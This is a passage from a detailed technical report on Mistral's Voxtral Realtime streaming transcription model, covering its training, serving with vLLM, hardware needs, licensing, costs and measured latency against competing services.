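The model can still make confident predictions under this penalty. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) explains that the penalty is zero when the normalizer Z equals 1. Z can equal 1 when the correct token's score is near 0 and all the others are far below it. Mistral says it aims to keep the normalizer "close to zero", but it must mean the logarithm of the normalizer.

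One of the two works Mistral cites for the penalty, *The Z-loss* (2016), could mislead anyone trying to reproduce the training, because it describes a different function with the same name. That function replaces the ordinary loss instead of adding a penalty to it, and it ignores the overall size of the scores, so it wouldn't hold log Z near zero.

### What Mistral left out

Mistral calls its training data "large-scale" but doesn't say how many hours it contains. The total can't be calculated from the batch size of about 370 hours, because Mistral hasn't published the number of updates and training may have used the same recordings several times.

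*Voxtral Realtime* also does not state where the audio came from, how much there was in each language, or whether people or machines wrote the transcripts. Kyutai, by contrast, published its total hours of audio, named its public datasets and described how it produced the transcripts.

Machine-written transcripts wouldn't necessarily be a weakness. Kyutai's model learned from transcripts by Whisper Medium, which averaged an error rate of 8.1% on the eight English test sets. After that stage alone, Kyutai's model scored 7.1%. Zeghidour and colleagues suspect that training on so much varied audio evened out Whisper's less systematic mistakes. Consistent mistakes would be harder to remove this way.

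The missing information makes Mistral's results harder to interpret. Voxtral Realtime's advantage over Kyutai's models may come from its design, its size or better data, and the published tests can't separate these causes. Outsiders also can't tell whether its high error rate in Arabic comes from a shortage of Arabic recordings.

Zheng's reproduction used twelve public English datasets with about 175,000 hours of raw audio, but it started from Mistral's finished weights and left the encoder unchanged. It shows that others can continue Mistral's training with public data, but it doesn't show that they could train an equally good model from scratch.

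### A separate decision to wait

Even during silence, Voxtral Realtime calculates a score for each of its 131,072 tokens before choosing to wait. Takagi and colleagues, who published a factorized version of delayed streams in October 2026, question whether this is necessary.

Their version first calculates the probability of waiting, b, which takes very little work. It calculates the vocabulary scores only if b is 0.5 or less:

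P(wait) = b

P(token) = (1 − b) × P(token, according to the language model)

For example, if b is 0.3 and the language model gives "minute" a probability of 90%, the combined probability of "minute" is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%. The model also leaves wait symbols out of the text it feeds back to the decoder.

For comparison, Takagi and colleagues trained standard delayed-streams models with Mistral's z-loss and adaptive RMS normalization. The new version had lower error rates than these models in both English and Japanese at every delay from 160 to 800 milliseconds, with the largest difference at 160.

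It skipped the vocabulary scores in every frame without text, at least two-thirds of all frames, but was only 2 to 3% faster than the standard design. Skipping them would probably speed up Voxtral Realtime only a little as well. In each frame, its decoder uses 3.4 billion parameters once and its encoder uses 970 million four times, which takes about 7.3 billion multiplications. The vocabulary scores account for roughly 0.4 billion of these, so skipping them in 70% of frames would save about 4% of the multiplications.

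The memory savings during training were much larger. With batches of 32 recordings, average memory use fell from 65 to 25 GiB in English and from 61 to 18 GiB in Japanese, while each training step took about as long as before. A standard model has to hold a score in memory for every vocabulary entry at every frame in a batch. For one of Mistral's 370-hour batches, that would be about 2.2 trillion scores, most of them probably for frames where the correct output is "wait".

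Takagi and colleagues also measured how well the language models still predicted ordinary text after learning to transcribe. Their measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. On the English text, perplexity rose from 59 for the original language model to about 229,000 for the standard design and 43,000 for the new one. Most of the difference between the two designs arose because the standard model gave 56% of its probability to the wait and word-start symbols. Excluding those symbols lowered its perplexity to about 50,000.

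Both versions had therefore lost most of their ability to predict text without audio. The test may exaggerate the loss, because the models had not seen text alone while learning to transcribe. Still, the results are a reason for caution about Mistral's claim that word grouping lets the decoder keep what it learned from text. Mistral's evidence for that claim is that the model made fewer transcription errors, and it hasn't published a text-only test of Voxtral Realtime. Voxtral Realtime's decoder is about four times as large as the one in this experiment, and Mistral trained all of its parameters, whereas Takagi and colleagues froze the original language model and trained small additions to it.

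## Running Voxtral Realtime: servers, hardware and licence

Most programs for serving language models wait for the complete input before they start, but Voxtral Realtime needs another 80 milliseconds of sound for every token. Mistral therefore worked with engineers at Meta and the developers of vLLM, one of these programs, to add live input to it. vLLM supported the model from release day, according to *Run Voxtral Mini 4B Realtime on vLLM with Red Hat AI* (Zelenović and Smith, 2026), a guide to running the model on Red Hat's version of vLLM.

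### Keeping a request open

A live transcription server has to keep receiving audio while it sends text, whereas a chatbot server receives the whole question before it starts sending the answer piece by piece.

One workaround is to send a new request for each piece of sound, containing everything so far. The server would then have to reprocess all the earlier input each time unless it kept its previous results. For every position in the input, each attention layer computes a key vector, which is used to calculate how relevant that position is to later ones, and a value vector, which holds the information passed to them. Servers store these vectors in a key-value cache. The sliding windows in Voxtral Realtime limit how much of this cache the model needs.

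vLLM could already reuse a cache when a new request began with the same input as an earlier one. But it might delete the cache between two pieces of sound to make room for other users, as vLLM explains in its post on live input. It also reuses the cache only in whole blocks, typically of 16 positions. Voxtral Realtime adds one position at a time, so the server would recompute up to 15 old positions for each new one, or 7.5 on average.

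vLLM now keeps one request open for the whole session:

1. The first request contains the silent padding and enough frames to cover the delay. At 480 milliseconds, that makes 39 positions: a start marker, 32 silent frames and six frames for the delay, according to *Voxtral Mini 4B Realtime 2602 GGUF*, the notes to a community version of the model.
2. The decoder produces one token.
3. The server adds the next 80 milliseconds of sound and that token to the same request, and reuses the cache.
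4. While the decoder processes this frame, the server collects the sound for the next one.

The last three steps repeat until the speaker disconnects.

An open request occupies GPU memory even if no sound arrives. When vLLM introduced the feature, the server didn't remove idle sessions, so anyone offering live captions to the public would have to close abandoned sessions themselves.

### One memory pool for the encoder and decoder

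vLLM divides the memory for its cache into blocks and keeps a table of which blocks belong to which session. This method, called paged attention, normally assumes that every part of the model advances by one position per step. In Voxtral Realtime, each step adds one position to the decoder's cache and four to the encoder's.

Mistral solved this by making the encoder's blocks four times as long as the decoder's, as described in *Voxtral Realtime*. If a decoder block holds 16 positions, the matching encoder block holds 64. Slot 10 in the table then refers to position 10 in the decoder and positions 40 to 43 in the encoder, counting from zero. The two caches can share one table and one pool of memory, so vLLM didn't need a separate memory system for speech.

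### Sending sound and receiving text

The user's program connects to the server through a WebSocket, a connection on which both sides can send messages at any time. The program sends short pieces of audio and receives text as the model generates it. vLLM's example program sends 4,096 bytes at a time, which is 128 milliseconds of audio at two bytes per sample and 16,000 samples a second.

The audio takes up 32 kilobytes a second. The messages encode it as text, which raises the rate by a third, to about 43. Most internet connections can easily handle that, though an unreliable one may still interrupt the audio.

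According to vLLM's code documentation, if audio is missing or the GPU runs short of memory, the server passes vectors of zeros to the decoder instead of crashing. This protects the other sessions, but the affected speaker's transcript may lose words.

The vLLM guide lists hangs and crashes in long sessions as a known problem and recommends restarting sessions periodically. Restarting also empties the decoder's window, so it would do the least harm during a break.

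### Memory and speed

Each of the model's 4.4 billion parameters takes up two bytes:

4.4 billion × 2 bytes = 8.8 GB

This matches the 8.87 GB download that Willison reported on launch day. The full Hugging Face repository is now 17.7 GB because it contains the weights in two formats, one of which works with Transformers, Hugging Face's software library. Users need only one of the two files.

vLLM recommends a GPU with at least 16 GB of memory. The weights leave about 7 GB for the caches and other working data. In antirez's program, a full decoder window takes up to 1.8 GB, which would leave room for three long sessions. That figure implies four bytes per stored number, so a server that uses two bytes could fit roughly twice as many.

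To keep up with one speaker, the model has to complete 12.5 decoder steps a second, or one every 80 milliseconds. A single 16 GB GPU exceeds this rate, according to the same guide. The server can process the newest frames from several speakers together, but each step then takes longer. If a step takes more than 80 milliseconds, all the transcripts fall behind.

Mistral claims "high throughput" for this setup but doesn't say how many simultaneous users it supports. The nearest published figure comes from the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of speech recognisers. The model transcribed 93.3 times as fast as real time and ranked 47th of 50 for speed, according to Codesota's *Voxtral-Mini-4B-Realtime-2602*. This doesn't mean that one GPU could serve 93 live speakers, because a server can process finished recordings in any order and batch size, but must produce every live speaker's next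 token within 80 milliseconds. Kyutai did publish a figure for live use, 400 simultaneous transcriptions on one H100. The lack of such a figure for Voxtral Realtime makes it harder to plan a large service.

### Versions for other software

Programmers quickly adapted the model to other software. Mistral thanks five of them by name in its report, including Salvatore Sanfilippo (antirez), who wrote the plain C version, which runs without vLLM or Python. The community version mentioned earlier works with llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers.

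For Apple computers, mlx-community's *Voxtral Mini 4B Realtime* offers a 16-bit version for MLX, Apple's machine-learning software, and links to a smaller 4-bit one. It lists no speed for either, and the error rates it lists are Mistral's. Both versions run on mlx-audio, which, according to its documentation, accepts live microphone input and can handle several streams at once.

The 4-bit version is quantized, meaning it stores each parameter with fewer bits. This saves memory but rounds the numbers, which can cause errors. The most detailed test of a compressed Voxtral Realtime is *Voxtral-Mini-4B-Realtime, FP8 dynamic (Round 2)*, an entry in an energy-saving competition posted on Hugging Face. The entrant converted most of the decoder to an 8-bit format called FP8, left the encoder at 16 bits, and compared the result with the original on an Nvidia RTX 4090, using FLEURS and Common Voice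 in all 13 languages.

Accuracy barely changed on average. The mean error rate went from 12.39% to 12.41% on FLEURS and from 18.22% to 18.55% on Common Voice. Individual languages changed more. The error rate for Spanish rose from 3.00% to 3.58% on FLEURS, while the rate for Japanese fell from 25.37% to 21.50% on Common Voice. Rounding is unlikely to have improved Japanese recognition by that much, so some of these differences are probably noise.

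These error rates aren't comparable with Mistral's. The original model had a 51% error rate on Chinese FLEURS in the competition entry's test, against 10.45% in Mistral's test at the default delay, which suggests a problem with the entry's setup or scoring. The comparison between the two versions is still useful because both went through the same process.

The entrant also tested MXFP8, another 8-bit format, which reduced the weights' memory use from 8.43 to 5.26 GiB:

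| Version | Energy for the full test | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 570.9 Wh | 3.84 hours |
| FP8 | 515.0 Wh | 4.40 hours |
| MXFP8 | 548.7 Wh | 5.83 hours |

Both compressed versions used less energy, but FP8 took 15% longer and MXFP8 took 52% longer. Smaller weights run faster only if the GPU also has efficient code for the new format. Two attempts at 4-bit compression failed to produce a working model. In one, the compression software crashed in the encoder, and in the other, vLLM couldn't load the result.

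The original version produced about 292,000 tokens in 13,813 seconds, or 21 a second. That is 1.7 times the rate needed for one live speaker, which is surprisingly low for such a powerful GPU. The 13,813 seconds may include loading files and scoring transcripts, so the GPU can probably produce tokens faster than this.

### Can it run on a phone or laptop?

Mistral advertised that the model "runs efficiently on edge devices", meaning devices such as phones and laptops that process data locally. VentureBeat reported that both February models run entirely on a smartphone or laptop, but ordinary users can't run Mini Transcribe V2 on their own devices because Mistral hasn't released its weights.

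The best available test of Voxtral Realtime on a laptop goes against the claim. Handy's *model detail*, from the makers of a dictation app, gives results for an 8-bit version of 4.73 GB on a laptop with an AMD Ryzen 4750U processor. The model ran at 0.9 times real time on the built-in GPU and 0.6 times on the main processor. After ten minutes of continuous speech, the transcript would be more than a minute behind on the GPU and almost seven minutes behind on the processor.

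Memory speed may explain much of this. For live speech, the computer has to read nearly all the weights once per frame. At 4.73 GB and 12.5 frames a second, that is about 59 GB a second. A laptop with two channels of DDR4-3200 memory, which was common when AMD released this processor in 2020, can read at most 51 GB a second. That alone would limit the model to about 0.87 times real time, close to the measured speed on the GPU.

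Newer laptops may well keep up, especially Apple's, many of which have at least twice that memory speed. A 4-bit version would also halve the data. On a phone, that version would need at least 2.2 GB for its weights and read about 28 GB every second, not counting the cache or other apps. That seems feasible on an expensive recent phone, but it might drain the battery quickly, and neither Mistral nor the makers of these compressed versions have published a phone test.

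So "edge" is a fair description of a desktop computer with a good graphics card and possibly of a fast laptop. For phones, the claim is plausible but untested. Someone building for weaker devices might start with a smaller model. Bartlett (2026), in *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers*, recommends IBM's Granite Speech 5.0 TurboCTC, which has 470 million parameters, takes up less than 1 GB and covers seven languages. Bartlett chose it for a voice assistant on a home computer, so it would need testing for live captions.

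### What the licence allows

The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use Voxtral Realtime, including in commercial products, without paying Mistral. They can also modify it and distribute or sell the result. Anyone who distributes it has to include a copy of the licence, keep the existing copyright notices and mark the files they changed. The licence grants no right to use Mistral's trademarks and comes without a warranty, so users bear the risk of the model's mistakes.

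The licence is also irrevocable, so if Mistral removed the files from Hugging Face, people who already had them could keep using and sharing them. This matters for products meant to outlast Mistral's usual support for a model.

Researchers have already used these rights. Fu and colleagues extended the model to detect when a speaker has finished, and Zheng trained it to write words sooner. They couldn't have made either change with only API access.

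Mistral's repository contains the model's weights, settings files and vocabulary, but not the training recordings, their transcripts or the training code needed to rebuild it. "Open weights" is therefore more accurate than "open source", the term some press coverage used.

### Features missing from Voxtral Realtime

Mistral AI's *Speech Transcription*, the overview of the February models, lists speaker labels, context biasing and word timestamps only for Mini Transcribe V2. Mistral AI's *Realtime* guide confirms that live transcription doesn't work with the speaker-label setting. The guide's sample programs receive text and status messages but no timestamps.

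The launch announcement was less clear about what each model could do. Mistral promoted real-time transcription of contact-centre calls, with speaker labels to separate agents from customers, and live subtitles, with context biasing for difficult names. Neither of the February models could do either job alone, because Voxtral Realtime lacked speaker labels and context biasing, and V2 needed a finished recording.

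A contact centre whose telephone system keeps the agent and customer on separate channels could run one stream for each, at twice the cost. For a meeting that uses a single microphone, an organisation could show live text from Voxtral Realtime and later replace it with a batch model's transcript with speaker labels.

Developers who run the open model can also estimate when each word ended by subtracting the delay from the time of its word-start symbol. In the earlier example, with a delay of 480 milliseconds, or six frames, the word-start symbol for "minute" appeared in frame 14. Subtracting six frames gives frame 8, which ends at 640 milliseconds, 40 milliseconds after the speaker finished the word. The estimate depends on the model writing each word on schedule, and words that share a word-start symbol would get the same time.

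There is no similar trick for context biasing. A company could train the open model further on recordings that contain its product names, but that is far more work than supplying a list.

### Mistral's API or a rented GPU

Mistral charges $0.006 per minute for Voxtral Realtime, or $0.36 per hour of audio. The price of a GPU depends on how long it runs, however many people are speaking. An organisation therefore breaks even when:

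average number of simultaneous speakers = GPU price per hour / $0.36

CloudPrice lists Amazon's g5g.xlarge, a machine with a 16 GB Nvidia T4g GPU, at $0.42 an hour. The API costs $0.36 per hour of audio, so the machine costs more than the API for one continuous speaker and less for two.

Suppose a conference venue captions each of its rooms for eight hours a day, 20 days a month, and turns the machine off at other times:

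| Rooms | Hours of audio | Mistral's API | Rented GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | $57.60 | $67.20 |
| 2 | 320 | $115.20 | $67.20 |
| 3 | 480 | $172.80 | $67.20 |

With three rooms, the venue would save about $106 a month, which would pay for perhaps an hour or two of an engineer's time. Someone has to install the server, update it and restart it when it hangs, so the API is probably cheaper overall for most organisations of this size.

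The rented GPU also compares less well with the API if it runs all the time. Over a 730-hour month it would cost $306.60, enough to transcribe about 852 hours of audio through the API. A company that transcribes 500 hours a month at unpredictable times would pay $180 for the API.

The example assumes that the T4g can run the model and handle three streams. CloudPrice lists it as suitable for the model, apparently because it has enough memory. But the T4g has no hardware support for bfloat16, the number format in vLLM's instructions, so it may need a different setup and may not be fast enough. On a GPU that costs $1 an hour, the break-even point rises to 2.8 simultaneous speakers.

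Someone who already has a suitable graphics card pays mainly for electricity. The RTX 4090 test used 570.9 watt-hours in 3.84 hours, an average of about 149 watts, which costs less than five cents an hour at $0.30 per kilowatt-hour. If the card cost $2,000 and had no other use, it would take about 6,300 hours of transcribing a single speaker to recover the price.

The delay is also easier to change through the API, which accepts a setting for each session, while vLLM users edit a settings file that comes with the model. Mistral AI gives an example that runs two streams of the same speech, one at 240 milliseconds for immediate text and one at 2,400 milliseconds for a more accurate version that replaces it. Through the API, two streams would presumably cost twice as much as one. On a rented machine, they might require two copies of the server, and two copies of the weights would not fit in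 16 GB.

### Who handles the audio

The API sends the speaker's audio to Mistral's servers. The open model can run on a computer in the same building as the speaker, so the audio can stay there. If the model runs on a rented GPU, Mistral never receives the audio, but the cloud provider's machine processes it.

Mistral says both February models support deployments that comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and HIPAA, the US law on health information, "through secure on-premise or private cloud setups". That claim is about private installations and may not cover an ordinary API account. Anyone can install Voxtral Realtime, but a private installation of V2 would require an agreement with Mistral. Local processing doesn't guarantee compliance, because a clinic still has to control who can read the transcripts and how long it keeps them.

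In the Voxtral 3 announcement, Mistral says organisations can control whether conversations are retained, both with its EU-hosted API and with self-deployment. Le Recul is more sceptical. It says customers' data is retained and warns that European hosting alone doesn't determine for how long. Organisations with confidential recordings should agree with Mistral on a specific retention period, or on no retention, before they use the API.

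### Voxtral 3 and the future of the open model

Mistral has moved its documentation for live transcription to Voxtral 3. The examples now use the new real-time model, and Mistral directs developers who still use the February models to a migration guide. The new model can detect when a speaker has finished, which helps a voice assistant decide when to answer.

Voxtral 3's weights aren't available for download. On 26 October 2026, six days after the launch, Bartlett found nothing from Voxtral 3 on Hugging Face. Two days later, Le Recul reported that Voxtral 3 was the first Voxtral generation with no downloadable models, as none of the four new ones could be downloaded.

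Mistral offers Voxtral 3 "for self-deployment", but customers have to contact its sales team to run the full system on their own servers or in a private cloud, according to Le Recul. They can keep their audio in-house, as with Voxtral Realtime, but only with Mistral's agreement and on its terms. They also can't count on having the rights to modify and redistribute the model, which Apache 2.0 gives them for Voxtral Realtime.

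This still appears to have been the case in early December. Mistral described the design of the new models in detail on 1 December, but its summary of the post does not mention releasing their weights. Voxtral Realtime therefore seems to remain the newest Mistral model for live transcription that people can run without a contract, and improvements to it will probably have to come from outside the company.

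## How quickly words appear: the 200-millisecond figure and measured delay

At launch, Mistral advertised Voxtral Realtime's latency as "configurable down to sub-200ms". The Decoder shortened this to "latency under 200 milliseconds". VentureBeat called Google's latest translation model, which has a two-second delay, ten times slower.

The advertised 200 milliseconds is a delay setting, and users wait longer than the set delay for each word. At the model's shortest setting, Zheng found that words typically appeared 0.77 seconds after the speaker finished them. At the default setting, the delay was typically 1.17 seconds.

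### From the end of a word to the screen

"Latency" can mean several things in live transcription:

- **Target delay** is the setting, which *Voxtral Realtime* defines as a minimum wait.
- **Emission delay** is the time from the end of a spoken word until the model has written the word's last token, counted in seconds of audio. It includes the target delay.
- **Computing time** is how long the server takes to process the newest frame.
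- **Network time** is how long the sound takes to reach the server and the text takes to come back.

Take the earlier example of "in a minute", where "minute" ends 600 milliseconds into the recording. Suppose the setting is 160 milliseconds, the server needs 40 milliseconds per frame, and the network adds 50 milliseconds in total:

| Step | Time added | Time since the word ended |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding up to a whole frame | 40 ms | 40 ms |
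| Target delay | 160 ms | 200 ms |
| One more frame, because the word-start symbol comes first | 80 ms | 280 ms |
| Computing | 40 ms | 320 ms |
| Network | 50 ms | 370 ms |

The emission delay is 280 milliseconds, and the user sees "minute" after 370. At the default setting of 480 milliseconds, the user would see the word after 690.

The user's own program can also add delay. vLLM's example program sends sound in 128-millisecond pieces, so it holds the beginning of each piece for 128 milliseconds before sending it.

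### What "under 200 milliseconds" refers to

The delay setting moves in steps of 80 milliseconds, so only 80 and 160 are below 200. At 80, a single-token word would take between 160 and 240 milliseconds to appear on the model's ideal schedule, depending on where in a frame it ends. A two-token word would take at least 240 milliseconds, as would any word at the 160 setting. Even if computation and network transfer took no time, only some single-token words at the lowest setting would appear within 200 milliseconds.

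Mistral's launch announcement describes the model's accuracy at delays of 480 milliseconds and 2.4 seconds, and the error tables in *Voxtral Realtime* start at 240 milliseconds. vLLM's guide gives an average error rate on FLEURS of 12.60% at 160 milliseconds, compared with 8.72% at the default setting, but has no figure for 80 milliseconds.

The same guide mentions an end-to-end delay of less than 500 milliseconds, which can't be right for complete words at the default setting because the schedule alone takes at least 560 milliseconds. Mistral now claims a delay under 500 milliseconds for the live model in Voxtral 3, which is more cautious than its February figure.

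VentureBeat's comparison is also flawed because Google's two-second delay includes translating the speech. Even if the two delays were comparable, Google's would be 2.6 times Zheng's figure of 0.77 seconds, not ten times.

### How Zheng measured the delay

Zheng's study of September 2026 argues that developers of models like Voxtral Realtime declare their latency instead of measuring it. Zheng therefore introduced a measure called aligned word emission delay:

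emission delay = length of audio received when the model writes the word's last token − time at which the spoken word ended

If "minute" ends 600 milliseconds into the recording and the model writes it after receiving 1,200 milliseconds of audio, the delay is 600 milliseconds. The measure leaves out computing and network time, so a slow laptop and a fast server would have the same measured delay.

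The delay is measured only for words that the model transcribed correctly, because a word it leaves out never appears and a word it adds has no end time in the recording. Zheng averages the delays within each recording and then takes the median over all the recordings, so single words can be much later than the published figures suggest.

The recordings come from eight English test sets: AMI (meetings), Earnings22 (investor calls), GigaSpeech, two LibriSpeech sets (audiobooks), SPGISpeech (financial recordings), TED-LIUM (talks) and VoxPopuli (parliamentary speeches). The error rate is the unweighted mean across the eight sets. Zheng used a private normalizer, so the error rates can be compared with each other but not with Mistral's.

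These are the results for the model as Mistral released it:

| Setting | WER | Median delay | 90th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ms | 12.67% | 0.77 s | 1.06 s | 1.32 s |
| 240 ms | 9.57% | 0.93 s | 1.10 s | 1.23 s |
| 480 ms | 8.31% | 1.17 s | 1.33 s | 1.41 s |
| 960 ms | 7.77% | 1.65 s | 1.80 s | 1.87 s |

Lowering the delay setting from 480 to 80 milliseconds saves 0.40 seconds but raises the number of errors by about half. The lowest setting also isn't consistently the fastest. In the slowest 5% of recordings, the average delay was at least 1.32 seconds at the 80-millisecond setting, compared with 1.23 seconds at 240 milliseconds.

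### Why the delay is so much longer than the setting

Zheng gives three reasons. The model must wait for the word to end and the set delay to pass, the decoder sometimes pauses after that, and it may need to output more tokens before a word is final.

These reasons don't seem to explain the whole gap. On the ideal schedule, rounding, the word-start symbol and any extra token should delay a typical English word only 120 to 200 milliseconds beyond the setting. But the median delay exceeds the setting by 690 milliseconds at all four settings.

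A longer delay setting gives the decoder more sound to work with, so any extra delay from hesitation should shrink. It does in the slowest recordings, where the 95th-percentile delay exceeds the setting by 1.24 seconds at 80 milliseconds and by 0.91 seconds at 960 milliseconds. The median excess doesn't change with the setting, which suggests that about half a second of it is a fixed offset.

The offset could be real. Mistral may, for example, have trained the model with later word times than Zheng used. But Zheng also trained a version on targets built from a forced aligner's word times, and its median delay still exceeded the setting by 670 milliseconds. The experiment may instead count frames in a way that adds half a second to every result. Zheng doesn't discuss the offset, so the differences between settings are more reliable than the absolute delays. If the offset comes from the counting,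 the typical delay at the lowest setting would be about a quarter of a second, still above 200 milliseconds.

### Retraining the model to write sooner

Zheng wanted the model to write each word as soon as it had enough evidence, rather than on Mistral's fixed schedule. This is hard to teach with ordinary training, which needs a correct frame for every token, because nobody knows in advance how early each word could safely appear.

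The retraining had two stages and changed only a small set of parameters added to the decoder. The first stage was Zheng's reproduction of Mistral's method. The second used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, which rewards good results without prescribing the correct output. GRPO has the model transcribe the same recording several times with some randomness, scores each attempt, and makes the choices in the better attempts more likely.

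The score combines accuracy and speed:

reward = (1 − WER) − λ × relative delay

The relative delay is 0 for the fastest attempt in the group and 1 for the slowest. The weight λ sets how much speed counts, and Zheng settled on 0.01. Suppose three attempts at a 20-word sentence turn out like this:

| Attempt | Errors | Relative delay | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.95 − 0.01 = 0.94 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.95 − 0 = 0.95 |
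| C | 2 | 0 | 0.90 − 0 = 0.90 |

B scores higher than A because it's faster, but C scores lower than both despite its speed. One error in 20 words lowers the reward by 0.05, five times the largest possible penalty for delay. At this weight, speed mostly matters between attempts that are equally accurate. It can still have a strong effect, because GRPO evaluates each attempt relative to the spread of rewards in its group. If all the attempts have the same number of errors, speed alone determines which ones the training favours.

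Since the delay counts only correctly transcribed words, a model might look fast by writing a few easy words and skipping the rest. To prevent this, Zheng counts speed only if an attempt gets a minimum share of the words right. But in Zheng's printed formula, an attempt below that minimum has no delay penalty, so it scores the same on delay as the fastest attempt. This probably did little harm, because skipped words also count as errors. An attempt that wrote two of 20 words would get a reward of 0.10.

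Zheng ran the second stage only at the 480 setting, but the model improved at all four:

| Setting | Original | After the first stage | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ms | 12.67%, 0.77 s | 10.91%, 0.75 s | 8.76%, 0.74 s |
| 240 ms | 9.57%, 0.93 s | 9.14%, 0.91 s | 8.18%, 0.86 s |
| 480 ms | 8.31%, 1.17 s | 8.24%, 1.15 s | 7.84%, 1.04 s |
| 960 ms | 7.77%, 1.65 s | 7.75%, 1.63 s | 7.66%, 1.53 s |

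At the lowest setting, the retrained model made 31% fewer errors than the original but was hardly any faster. At 480 milliseconds, it made 6% fewer errors and wrote words 0.13 seconds sooner. The retrained model at 240 milliseconds also made slightly fewer errors than the original at 480 and wrote words 0.31 seconds sooner, which may be the most useful result for a developer.

Some of the improvement probably comes from specialising in English. Four of the eight test sets also belong to collections that Zheng used for training, which may have helped the retrained model on those sets. Zheng tried larger values of λ, up to 0.075, and found similar trade-offs, with a small advantage at the 80 setting and more errors at longer ones. Zheng did not compare the results with a λ of zero, so it isn't clear how much of the gain in accuracy would have come from rewarding accuracy alone.

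Lin and colleagues' model started from Voxtral Realtime, but it can write several tokens per frame and sets its own wait for each word. On AISHELL-1, a Mandarin test set, it had a character error rate of 1.53% with a mean latency of 32 milliseconds. When they forced the same model to wait 640 milliseconds after each boundary, it scored 1.58% with a mean latency of 401 milliseconds. With a forced wait of 80 milliseconds, the error rate rose to 3.48%.

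So most characters needed almost no waiting, while a few needed much more than 80 milliseconds. The balance between accuracy and latency depended on the reward, and a version with a single reward for the whole sentence had a lower error rate (1.09%) but a mean latency of 346 milliseconds. AISHELL-1 is also fairly easy, so the advantage may be smaller in noisy conversation.

### The Artificial Analysis streaming test

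In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) published a test of live transcription services, aimed mainly at voice agents (programs that hold spoken conversations). The test uses the same eight hours of English audio as the firm's batch test.

The firm sends each recording to the service at the speed of real speech, usually in pieces of 20 milliseconds. When a separate program, Silero VAD, detects that the speaker has stopped, the firm signals the service to finish its transcript and starts a timer. The timer stops when the next final transcript arrives, so the result includes computing and network time. The firm also records the first text of any kind that arrives after the signal, which is usually a partial transcript.

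For services that don't accept such a signal, Artificial Analysis waits up to two seconds for a final transcript and uses a partial one if none arrives.

| Service | WER, first partial | WER, final | Time to final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe v2 Realtime | 3.65% | 3.64% | 0.14 s |
| Cartesia Ink-2, with the tester's signal | 4.33% | 3.66% | 0.09 s |
| GPT Realtime Whisper | 7.5% | 5.1% | Not stated |
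| **Voxtral Realtime** | **9.6%** | **5.3%** | **Not stated** |
| Deepgram Nova-3 Realtime | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0.06 s |
| Deepgram Flux | 7.36% | 7.36% | 0.02 s |

Voxtral Realtime's final transcripts were more accurate than Deepgram's but had about 45% more errors than Scribe v2 Realtime's. The announcement gave times only for the leading services in each category, which didn't include Voxtral.

Voxtral also had the largest gap in error rate between the first partial and the final transcript, at 4.3 percentage points against an average of about 0.7. The first partial was most likely missing the last few words, which the model had not yet output. Corrections could cause such a gap in a service that revises its text, but Voxtral Realtime writes each word once. Artificial Analysis warns against comparing the two error rates directly, because the first partial usually reflects an earlier point in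 the model's output.

That makes it possible to estimate how far behind the speaker the text was. The recordings average about 32 seconds in AgentTalk and 11.4 in VoxPopuli, and the firm cuts most of the Earnings22 calls into pieces of about 30 seconds. If every transcript lacked the last second of speech, the error rate would rise by about:

0.5 × 1/32 + 0.25 × 1/11.4 + 0.25 × 1/30 = 4.6%

A gap of 4.3 points therefore corresponds to about 0.94 seconds of missing speech. This rough figure assumes that people speak at a steady pace and that missing words explain the whole gap. The true delay would be a little longer, because Silero VAD needs some silence before it detects the end of speech.

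The firm uses each provider's recommended configuration, which for Voxtral is presumably the 480-millisecond setting. At that setting, the ideal schedule would give an emission delay of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 seconds, while Zheng measured 1.17 seconds. The firm's estimate falls between these figures but also includes computing and network time, so it can't be used to determine whether Zheng's figures are half a second too high. It suggests that the text runs about a second behind the speaker when people use the model through a real service.

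### Newer streaming models

Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming, released on 1 October 2026, took first place in the same test for both partial and final transcripts, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming claims the top speech-to-text accuracy spot* (2026). Its final error rate was 2.5%, less than half of Voxtral Realtime's in June, and its final transcript arrived after 0.13 seconds.

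The journalist 李, in *微软上新三款语音AI模型*, gives scores for several of the 38 models in the October ranking:

| Service | Final WER | Time to final | Price per 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming | 2.5% | 0.13 s | $9.00 |
| Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0 | 2.7% | 0.49 s | Not stated |
| Muse Voice Transcribe | 3.1% | 0.16 s | $3.00 |
| Cartesia Ink Preview | 3.1% | 0.11 s | Not stated |
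| Scribe v2 Realtime | 3.6% | 0.14 s | $6.50 |

Microsoft's price is discounted until the end of the year. Voxtral Realtime costs $6 per 1,000 minutes, twice as much as Muse Voice Transcribe, which had a much lower error rate than Voxtral did in June.

### Why these times aren't comparable with Zheng's

Scribe v2 Realtime's 0.14 seconds and Voxtral's 1.17 seconds measure different things, so they don't show that Scribe is eight times as fast.

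Zheng measures delay from the end of each spoken word. Artificial Analysis measures it once per recording or piece, starting after Silero VAD has detected the silence and the tester has sent the signal. By then, a service may have finished most of its work. If it has already sent a final transcript, Artificial Analysis uses the latest one. Deepgram Flux's 0.02 seconds therefore can't be the time it needs to recognise a word.

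In the middle of a sentence, Voxtral Realtime has to wait for more sound to arrive at normal speed. Once the server receives the signal that the speaker has finished, it can add silent frames and process them as fast as the GPU allows. At the 480-millisecond setting, finishing the last word might take eight frames, or 640 milliseconds of audio. A GPU that needs 20 milliseconds per frame could process them in 160 milliseconds. If the software works this way, Voxtral's time to a final transcript could be far shorter than its emission delay.

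A fair comparison would require measuring every service's emission delay on the same recordings. Mistral left the delays of commercial rivals out of its report, saying that each defines delay differently.

### Voice agents

Mistral recommends the 480-millisecond setting for voice agents. An agent can answer only after it has received the user's last words and decided that the user has finished. Voxtral Realtime doesn't detect the end of a turn, so the developer needs a separate program for this.

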